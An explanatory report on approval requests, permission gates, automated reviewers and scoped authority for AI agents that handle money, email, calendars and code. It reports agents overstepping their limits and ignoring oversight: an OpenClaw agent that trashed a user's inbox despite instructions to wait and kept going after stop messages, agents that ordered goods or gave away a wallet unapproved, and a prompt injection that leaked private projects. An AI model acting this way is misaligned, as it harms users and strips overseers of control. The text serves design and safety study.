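# How AI agents show the limits of their authority and ask for approval over money, calendars and accounts

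## What an agent may do alone and what needs a person's approval

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by acting in other software, such as a shop, an inbox or a calendar. A chatbot asked about a late parcel writes a reply, while an agent with access to the shop's website can open the order and request a refund. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched agents called dots in September 2026. They can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and help with budgeting, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot has its own computer and keeps working between conversations in whatever apps the user has connected. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager.

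In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The agent checks the shop's price-match policy on its own, but starts a refund request only "once you approve".

A tool call is a single operation that an agent asks other software to perform, such as sending an email. One task can take dozens of tool calls, far more than most users would want to check, but few users would leave every one to the agent. The decision boundary is the line between what the agent may decide alone and what the user must decide. (In machine learning, the term instead means the surface at which a classifier switches from one label to another.) At the boundary, the agent sends an approval request, a message asking the user to allow or refuse a specific action before it happens. Until the user answers, the request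 is a pending approval and the agent does not take the action.

Suppose Marta, who lives in the euro area, has connected an agent to her bank, email, calendar and password manager. On Monday morning she asks it to pay an electrician's €480 invoice that arrived by email on Friday, move Thursday's meeting with three colleagues to next week, and close her account with an online shop she hasn't used for years. She can safely leave most of the work to the agent, such as finding the invoice, comparing the four calendars and finding the shop's closure page. The riskier steps are the final ones, when the agent sends the money, changes the meeting in everyone's calendar and closes the account.

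### Ability and authority

Marta's agent can do much more than these three jobs, because a login usually lets it do everything the account's owner can. Authority is what the user has permitted the agent to do, as distinct from what it is technically able to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid order for a stockbroker but whose rules forbid it to place one. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states that "alignment is not a substitute for authorization", meaning that a model that tries to do what people want still needs permission to do it.

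How much surplus ability an ordinary login carries is easiest to see in software work, where somebody has counted. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant whose user wants a summary of the open issues in one project on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. The job needs two tools, both read-only, in that one project. With a common type of access token the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can reach. (Parkinson and colleagues use "effective authority" for everything an agent can cause a system to do, which in the terms above is ability.)

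Giving an agent access beyond what a task needs is risky because agents read text that strangers wrote. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. A token limited to reading one project would have stopped the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write permission, so the user is again tempted to grant a broad token. Agents also don't reliably limit themselves. The same paper cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in over 30% of cases.

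Something other than the login therefore has to limit an agent's authority, and the firmest limits are those set on the account itself. Google lets an app ask for one of several levels of access to Gmail. One level allows it only to send email, another only to read it, and the broadest allows it to permanently delete all email, bypassing the trash. An agent with send-only access cannot empty an inbox, whatever anyone tells it. But these levels are coarse. An agent allowed to send a note to the electrician can also send a resignation letter to Marta's employer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues for much finer permissions, which would specify the resource, the operation, a limit on value, an expiry date and any approval required. For the invoice, such a permission might allow one payment of up to €480 to the electrician's account before Friday, once Marta has agreed.

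An agent product's settings can also determine when the agent must ask for approval, but changing them typically does not change what the agent can access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* states that changing an app's permission does not revoke access the user has already granted. To revoke it, the user has to disconnect the account.

A written instruction to the agent is the weakest of these means, because it steers the model but nothing outside the model enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. In the paper, overreach means an action beyond the task the user gave, even if it looks helpful. If Marta asks her agent to pay the electrician and it also books next year's inspection, the booking is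 overreach even if she would have been glad of it.

### Four questions about undoing an action

An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo, or that somebody can undo only with significant money or effort or with someone else's consent. The definition is deliberately broad because few everyday actions are impossible to undo, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what a user would want to know. It helps to ask who, if anyone, can undo the action, how much money or effort that would take, and how long it will remain possible.

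| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who? | At what cost? | Until when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Sometimes | Normally the recipient has to agree | Weeks of waiting, possibly the whole sum | Freely only before the bank sends it |
| Returnable purchase | Yes | The buyer, on the shop's terms | Little before shipping; postage and effort after | The shop's return deadline |
| Sent email | Only during a sending delay | The sender | Nothing | Seconds |
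| Cancelled meeting, guests already told | In part | The organiser, if the guests are still free | A second notice and some goodwill | Until the guests fill the slot |
| Deleted account | Depends on the service | The user or the provider's staff | Proof of ownership, perhaps lost data | Until the provider erases the data |

Of the five, the bank transfer most often surprises people, because a bank can't simply take back money it has sent. A Czech Ministry of Finance Q&A (2024) on the EU rules for instant euro payments describes settlement through the central banks' own system as "final and irrevocable". The payer can request a recall, and the payments company Tazapay explains that the recipient's bank must respond within 15 banking business days, but that a positive response normally depends on the recipient's consent. The recipient must also consent under a procedure described by CFONB (2025),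 the French banking standards body, for reversing transfers that a bank duplicated or misdirected through a technical fault. If the invoice in Marta's inbox is a forgery with a different account number on it, her bank would normally need the forger's consent to recover the payment.

A delay can make an action reversible. Gmail waits briefly before sending a message and shows an "Undo" button in the meantime. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists delays of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, after which the message can't be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. An agent's designer can similarly have it hold a payment until the evening, or a cancellation notice for an hour, and tell the user what is about to happen. The length of the delay has to suit the circumstances. Thirty seconds helps a person who has just pressed send and spotted a wrong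 name, but it is little use to Marta, who is in another meeting while her agent works.

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to classify the effects of an agent's actions on a phone. The first version graded actions by whether they could be reversed instantly, in several steps, or only with outside help. Twelve experts in four workshops found this too simple. Some apps let a user retract a message, but only within two minutes. An order is easy to cancel before the shop ships it, but afterwards the buyer has to send the goods back. The revised scheme added time limits and stages, along with a separate category for effects that remain after a reversal, such as the confirmation emails that follow a cancelled order. Marta's meeting belongs in that category, because her calendar can return to its old state while three colleagues still have a cancellation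 notice in their inboxes.

The scheme also based an action's impact on how much say people would want in it. Annotators rated the impact minimal if an agent could safely do it without asking, moderate if they would want to confirm it or see a summary first, and significant if they would insist on stepping in themselves, as with permanently deleting an account. Of 209 recorded actions, they rated 26.8% minimal, 49.3% moderate and 23.9% significant. These shares don't reflect ordinary phone use, because Zhang and colleagues had asked participants to look for actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. In samples from two older collections, which were mostly browsing and searching, only 7.8% and 1.9% of actions were rated moderate or higher.

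Two annotators first rated each action. They agreed on its level of impact 95.0% of the time but on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. Some of that difference is because reversibility had five options and impact had three. Even so, people reading an approval request will probably interpret the word "reversible" in different ways, and a specific statement such as "You can cancel free of charge until Thursday" is much clearer.

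OpenAI lists three reasons for an agent to ask first: the action is irreversible, it affects another service, or it exposes sensitive information. An agent that reads Marta's bank statements changes nothing in her account, but she may well want a say in whether it reads them.

### What an approval settles

Agents stop to consult their users for several reasons, and the messages can look alike. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models separates two of these reasons. Claude may need permission to use a tool, for instance to delete files, or it may have a clarifying question, such as which database to use. Marta's agent is asking a clarifying question if it asks whether she prefers Tuesday or Wednesday. Her answer, "Tuesday", gives the agent information but does not obviously permit it to send three people a new invitation, and she may only have been thinking aloud. An approval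 request would be "Move the meeting to Tuesday at 10:00 and notify the three guests?" A designer can put both kinds of question on one screen, provided the user can tell which answer will make the agent act.

An identity check establishes who is at the keyboard. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the guide to an agent named Grok Bot, describes how the agent hands over control of its computer when a site requires a password or a two-factor code, so that the user types it in person. A code from Marta's phone is good evidence that she is there, but by itself it is poor evidence that she has read the payee's name and the amount. Pressing "Allow" doesn't establish identity either, since anyone holding her unlocked phone can do it.

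An agent has to ask for approval before the first step that other people will notice, which may be well before the step that looks final. According to xAI's guide, an approval "does not reverse work already completed". If Marta's agent has already emailed her colleagues to propose Tuesday, she can still refuse to move the meeting, but she can't stop those emails.

Products differ on what happens when nobody answers an approval request. In Anthropic's system, the work pauses and the request can stay pending indefinitely. Grok Bot also waits if the request comes up in a chat the user has open. If the work started without the user, as with a scheduled routine, the request expires after about ten minutes and the action does not run.

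### Who or what decides

Asking the user to approve every action, though simplest, can cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine approval requests. *Access Control for Agentic AI* classes this as a security vulnerability in its own right. Current products therefore rely on some mixture of three methods described by Yan. The user can decide each action as it comes up. In automated review, a model decides whether an action may go ahead or must be referred to the user. The user can also set a standing rule, which decides in advance whether the agent may take a kind of action, must ask first or must never take it.

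*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 14 let users write rules, and 16 let users set the agent's scope, such as which folders it could open. Wang and colleagues argue that rules alone are not enough, because a user cannot foresee every permission a task will need. Marta, for example, does not know that the old shop account still has a gift-card balance. Automated review can handle such surprises, but it is fallible, and OpenAI warns that its own version "can make mistakes".

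A standing rule is also of limited use for payments because it is stored inside the agent product, where a shop or a bank cannot see it. Payment companies address this with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy and within what limits.

Marta has no mandates and only one standing rule. Her agent must ask before it makes a payment, changes anything other people will see, or deletes anything. By lunchtime she has three requests waiting for her approval.

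## The inbox deleted despite an instruction to ask first

In February 2026 an AI agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to do nothing until she approved. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps; Yue used a Mac mini and WhatsApp. Her post about the episode had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

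Almost everything publicly known about the episode comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* raises the possibility that none of it was real, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses the word "reportedly". But the story is probably accurate in outline, because it reflects badly on Yue, who told it, and fits how the software worked at the time.

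### What she asked and what the agent did

Most retellings use the phrase "confirm before acting", which is Yue's own shorthand. Her actual message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, asked the agent to check "this inbox too" and suggest what it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, and the inbox she added was her personal one. The same routine had worked for weeks on a "toy" inbox of unimportant mail, which Yue later said had made her overconfident.

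Yue's screenshots, as Willison describes them, show the agent running one command after another to find and remove old messages. At 6:00 pm she asked it what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes there.

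Accounts of the damage vary. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told an audience at the Mobile World Congress trade fair that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes a reply from the agent that described "hundreds of emails", some trashed and some archived. Archiving only removes a message from the inbox, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered most of them, though she would have had to sort through hundreds of messages.

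### Why the instruction lost its hold

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that her instruction was lost in the process. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For an agent, that text includes the user's messages, its own replies and the contents of every email it opens. When the window fills up, the agent's software compacts older material by replacing it with a summary, so that the work can continue. Tom's Hardware compares this to the way the JPEG format shrinks a photograph by discarding detail. A summary of a long session full of emails can easily leave out one short sentence. In Yue's case, the summary may have kept the wider job of archiving old mail, and the agent carried on with it.

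The toy inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction. Weeks of success there showed that the agent followed the instruction while it was still in context, but not how the agent would act after compaction removed it.

When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her instruction, its reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict the compaction explanation, but her question had just put the instruction back into the context window, so the reply reveals little about what the window contained an hour earlier. Compaction remains the most likely cause, though a leftover instruction to "be proactive" is another possibility. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier gone through the agent's instruction files and deleted every such line she could find. She thought she might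 have missed one, and said she had not yet figured that part out.

A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after three new messages telling it not to. It probably did so because OpenClaw's software aborted a task only when the user sent the single word "stop", and passed any other wording to the model as ordinary text. PC Gamer points out that Yue tried several variations but never sent the word on its own. In the release notes for version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases, which covers two of Yue's three messages. "Stop don't do anything" is not among the phrases listed, and a stop phrase still has to be the whole message. A stop button in the chat would mean that people in a panic don't have to guess the right wording.

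### Four places to keep a boundary

Yue set the boundary in the conversation, which is the easiest way to set one but also makes it the easiest to lose. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that compaction can remove a boundary stated in conversation, and recommends a permission rule for any boundary that has to last. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide for OpenClaw users, lists instructions that exist only in the chat as by far the most common reason an agent "forgets".

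Saving the instruction in the agent's memory file would have helped, because that file survives compaction. It would probably have been enough if the missing instruction was the whole problem. OpenClaw has also added a setting that lets users choose which written instructions the software restores after compaction. The model still has to obey them, though, and Wang and colleagues consider a written policy of this kind "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". After the episode, Yue's agent recorded a "hard rule" in its memory to show her the plan and get explicit approval before executing it, but that rule also depends on the model obeying it.

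A developer can also train a model to pause before any large deletion, and compaction can't remove that tendency because it isn't stored in the context window. In Yue's case, whatever caution the model had learned didn't stop it from running a command it had itself labelled a "nuclear option". Better training would make such failures rarer, but it couldn't supply this particular user's preferences. OpenClaw's website opens with the promise that it "clears your inbox", and another user might have been delighted with a bulk deletion. OpenClaw advises users to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and to limit how much damage could follow.

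The third place is a software gate, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. OpenClaw already had one. Its *Exec approvals* (2026), in a version dated two days before Yue's post, describes three settings: never ask, ask about commands that are not on an approved list, or ask about every command. When approval is needed, the command waits while the user chooses to allow it once, always allow it or deny it. Users can have these requests forwarded to a chat app and answer them there. If nobody answers in time, the gate blocks the command by default. With the strictest setting and this default, the first trash command would not have run unless Yue approved it.

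However, OpenClaw leaves this gate off for personal agents unless the user turns it on. OpenClaw calls this default "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about ease of use. Yue's screenshots show commands running one after another, which suggests that her gate was off.

Turning it on might not have been enough either, because the approved list at that time named whole programs. Yue's screenshots show the agent searching her mail with a program named gog, and it presumably used the same program to trash messages. If she had chosen the middle setting and pressed "Always allow" at the first harmless search, every later gog command would have run without a prompt, including deletions. In the current version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, "Always allow" applies only to the exact command and the folder in which the user approved it. Users can also write rules about a command's arguments, so that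 searches run without approval but deletions need it.

Yan built a gate between the agent and its tools. It sorts each tool by what it can do, such as delete or spend, rather than by name, and applies the user's rule for that kind of action. A rule of "ask before deleting" would then cover any mail program the agent started using, as long as the gate had sorted the program correctly.

An agent must also be unable to change or bypass the approval check. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the software enforces the permission rules, not the model. OpenClaw has a tool that lets an agent change some of its own settings, but the tool blocks changes to those that control approvals.

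The last place to set a limit is the login, where it would have held whatever happened on the Mac mini. Yue wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access to Gmail, and Google's servers would have rejected every attempt to move a message. But once Yue had approved the list, she would have had to trash the messages herself or give the agent wider access to do it. OpenClaw recommends starting with the smallest access that works and widening it with experience. Yue started with a small inbox, but the agent could presumably delete messages from the beginning.

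The same limit works for money. Landymore reports that a researcher at OpenAI claims to have lost $450,000 when an OpenClaw agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet gave everything in it to a stranger who begged for money. If the wallet had held only $50, he could not have lost more than that, however persuasive the stranger was.

### A sample boundary statement

Users can't tell which of these places holds a particular limit unless the product shows them. Suppose that Marta's email is with Gmail, that her agent's login covers reading, sending and trashing messages but not erasing them for good, and that a gate checks each tool call. A statement for her inbox could look like this:

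| Part | What the agent does or doesn't do | Enforced or requested? |
|---|---|---|
| Does alone | Reads and searches mail in this account only | Enforced by the login |
| Does alone | Saves replies as drafts without sending them | Enforced by the gate |
| Does alone | Opens only the messages a task calls for | Requested of the model |
| Asks first | Sends a message | Enforced by the gate |
| Asks first | Moves messages to the trash | Enforced by the gate |
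| Asks first | Acts on a message that looks like a forgery | Requested of the model |
| Never does | Sends a message to more than 20 people | Enforced by the gate |
| Never does | Follows instructions in other people's emails | Requested of the model |
| Cannot do | Erases messages for good or empties the trash | Enforced by the login |
| Cannot do | Forwards all new mail to another address | Enforced by the login |

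Marta shouldn't rely on a "requested" line to protect anything she can't risk losing. The line about other people's emails matters most, since anyone can write to her, and OpenClaw concedes that even strong instructions to the model have not solved this problem. Such a line should still appear, with its label, because "never" sounds reassuring on its own. Yue's sentence would have appeared under "asks first" with the label "requested", which might have made her hesitate before giving the agent access to her real inbox.

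"Never" means that a rule blocks the action, while "cannot" means that the agent lacks the access it would need. Marta's login would let the agent write to 500 people, and only a rule in the gate prevents this. She could change that rule in a moment. To let the agent permanently delete messages, she would have to grant it new access through Google.

A "cannot" line also has to be true of every route the agent could take. Marta has connected her password manager too. If it holds her Google password, the agent may be able to sign in to Gmail's website and empty the trash there, which would make both "cannot" lines wrong. The product has to check for such routes before it shows those lines, or keep that password away from the agent.

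The software should fill in the last column from the settings in force. If the model writes it, Marta may be reading another "hard rule" that no setting enforces. OpenClaw has a command that lists the policy the user requested, the policy on the machine where commands run, and the result of combining them. That output is meant for technical users, but a product could build a plain-language statement from the same information.

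### Drafted, waiting for you, sent

While the agent works, Marta also needs to know which of these lines it has reached. Yue had to piece this together from raw commands scrolling through a chat. The opposite fault is a friendly summary that blurs what has happened. If Marta asks her agent to clear out old newsletters and answer two routine emails, "I've taken care of the newsletters and the replies" could mean that everything is finished or that nothing has left her account. A clearer report would be:

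- Drafted: a reply to Jana about Saturday. It is in your drafts folder, and Jana has not received it.
- Waiting for you: moving 214 newsletters to the trash. None of them has moved yet.
- Sent: a reply to the dentist confirming 3 pm on Friday. You approved it at 10:41, and it went out at 10:42.

Each entry describes the state of Marta's account, so she can check it without asking the agent. She can leave the draft until the evening, and the newsletters will stay where they are until she answers. If she lets the agent start on them and then stops it, the report should give counts, such as "60 in the trash, 154 still in the inbox", because she couldn't work out what to restore from the word "stopped" alone.

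These labels should come from the software that carries out or blocks the action, because a model can write "sent" when an email wasn't sent, or "drafted" when it was. OpenClaw's gate posts its own notices when a command finishes or the gate refuses it, and a product could base its progress report on those. For purchases, the labels would be "in the basket", "waiting for you" and "ordered". The OpenAI agent that ordered eggs without its user's approval skipped the "waiting for you" stage.

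### Whether anyone will read it

Most people won't read a ten-line statement. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions on a screen before installation, and according to Yan, a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues found that people overlook or misunderstand such permissions. Users are likely to do the same with an agent's statement if they see it only once, during setup, and can dismiss it with a button.

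Marta doesn't need to see all ten lines at once. Since 2015 Android has let apps request sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera, when they first need them. An agent can likewise show the relevant line when the task reaches it: "Move 214 newsletters to the trash? You can restore them for 30 days." Marta can answer that without reading about forwarding addresses. A "cannot" line can appear when she asks for something it rules out, such as emptying the trash. Showing a line at every step would cause approval fatigue, so the gate should show one only for actions that need her decision.

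But this works reliably only for the lines that software enforces. The gate can show the line about trashing because it detects the trash command before it runs. It has no such signal to detect when the model starts following a stranger's instructions, or when compaction has removed the sentence that would have made the model ask. Marta therefore needs to see the "requested" lines before the work begins, preferably when she connects the account. Her statement has only three of them, so she might read them.

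## Permission prompts in coding agents

Most of the evidence on how people answer approval requests in daily work comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. A coding agent edits a program's files, runs commands to test it and downloads other code it depends on. The most detailed figures concern Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their users answer far more requests in a day than Marta will, and usually know more about the actions they are asked to approve.

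### Allow once, always allow or deny

In Claude Code's manual mode, a typical prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, "npm test". The user can allow the command once, allow it and all later commands of that form, or refuse. According to Anthropic, the second option saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project, whereas permission to edit files ends with the session. In Codex, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026).

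As with OpenClaw's approved list, "always allow" can cover far more than the user meant to permit. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or upload them to a stranger's server. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026, and rules like the Python one were common.

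A refusal can be harder to interpret than an approval. In Claude Code, a plain "No" normally stops the agent, while a "No" with a comment gives the model a reason and lets it continue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Eventually the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Someone who won't let an agent read a password file may mean "not that file" or "nothing that needs my password", and Salerno and colleagues want products to let users say which. If Marta refuses a bank transfer to the electrician, she may object to the transfer or to the invoice itself, and an agent that doesn't know which might try her card instead.

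Codex reduces the number of prompts with a sandbox, a protected work area where the agent can act without asking. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that by default the agent can read files, edit those in the project folder and run routine commands there. It needs approval to go further, for example to change files elsewhere or use the internet. The operating system enforces these limits, which also apply to any program the agent starts.

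*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, about one in every 14, would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Automated review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and the other three ended with a question to the user. The snapshot counts the interruptions avoided but doesn't measure whether the 713 approvals were right. The ratios also depend on the work and on how the user set up the sandbox. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends changing the sandbox first, for instance by adding a folder the agent uses every day.

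### The evidence on approval fatigue

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern safe commands that a careful reader would approve too, so these rates don't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently object to some requests. But the button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", so many of those users may simply have wanted changes.

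A better test of permission prompts is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

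The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because roughly five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They were working in a test environment, where a mistake would do them no harm, and may have been less careful than with their own files. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers, not a change measured in the same person over time. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in the result. Even if careful programmers do three times as well on their own projects, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

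Some prompts also don't show enough for the user to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. In one such prompt, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

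Many users respond by getting rid of the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them, and only three said they read them carefully. Anthropic, drawing on much larger numbers, reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

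Experienced users are more likely to use automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that with experience, users move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although people who trust agents may also be more likely to keep using them for 750 sessions.

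### How programmers say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some overlap between the answers. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are volunteers describing their own habits, the figures probably overstate how careful they are.

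About three-quarters of the respondents look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all are more willing to grant read-only access, while 69.2% are less willing to allow deletion and 23.4% would never allow it. When an agent asks to delete something, one interviewee asks "why do you want to delete this?" and, if the answer is good enough, prefers to delete it personally. Marta has already gone further than most of these programmers would, since 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

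Whether the user can undo an action also affects these decisions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action, and that products reserve stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. A deletion that is trivial with a backup can be disastrous without one, and the command alone doesn't show whether a backup exists.

The interviews also give reason not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. One interviewee approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Another was concerned about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring". A product that turned such approvals into a standing rule would keep applying decisions the user had barely considered. If Marta approves ten small payments in a row, the agent shouldn't conclude that she no longer wants to be asked about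 the eleventh.

### A second model as the reviewer

Automated review is meant to relieve tired people of routine decisions. Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, as a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026). In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

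Auto mode first applies the user's own rules. It generally lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without further checks, because the user can inspect the edits later in version control, which stores earlier versions of the files. A second model reviews most of the remaining actions. It first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

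The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they could lead the checker to approve a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where a stranger may have planted instructions. Without this material, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the checker may be unable to tell whose job it is.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers saw, far more than the testers did. An earlier test used 52 subtler cases, all real actions in which the agent had tried to help but had gone beyond what the user authorised. The checker missed 17% of them, or about nine. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews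 each action.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user wrote "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the checker treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Under Anthropic's current, stricter rules, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite, and this normally covers only one action. Yan has also tested automated review on everyday errands, where a request can likewise fall short of consent.

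### An experiment with written scope

A permission checker can approve the wrong action because it judges badly or because the request didn't state the limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these causes in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave each of three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task has a reference answer that lists the objects the agent may change, and an action that targets anything else counts as out of scope. For example, one request asks the agent to delete stale files from certain experiments but doesn't say whose, and the reference answer allows it to delete only the user's own.

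The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions in total. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised actions. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the checkers could distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorised ones.

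For 132 of the 143 actions, however, the rule that put them out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a careful human reviewer with the same material couldn't have known about it either. The benchmark omits such rules on purpose, so its miss rates shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary use. They are better evidence of how much a short request leaves unspecified. When a request named its target directly, the agents proposed out-of-scope actions in at most 3% of cases. With the broadest requests, two of the agents each did so in 31% of cases, and Codex did so in 75%.

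Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions to the checkers, without carrying them out, and changed one thing at a time. Using stronger models from the same companies didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the cases that reached its second stage, and the product treats a missing verdict as a block. Giving a set of models more information about each target, such as its owner, didn't help overall either. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't show whether the agent may act on it unless somebody has said that colleagues' files are off limits.

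Adding one statement of scope to the request made a large difference. For the file-deletion task, the statement was that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called Alex and to one named component.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With written scope | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With written scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
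| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ from the earlier ones because the checkers aren't consistent. Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds. The range for Codex covers two runs.

Information about the targets became useful once the limits were explicit. In a separate comparison across several models, written scope reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the outputs of the agent's tools reduced them to 2%. With both, the checker could identify whose job the agent was about to cancel and take ownership into account.

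Some of the remaining errors occurred because Codex's checker treated low impact as a substitute for permission. The checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. For 15 of these, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible or small. A checker like that might let Marta's agent book next year's inspection because she could cancel it for free.

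Stating the scope in writing also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues had each agent repeat all 128 tasks with the scope statements included, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code's result was lower partly because unrelated failures left tasks unfinished.

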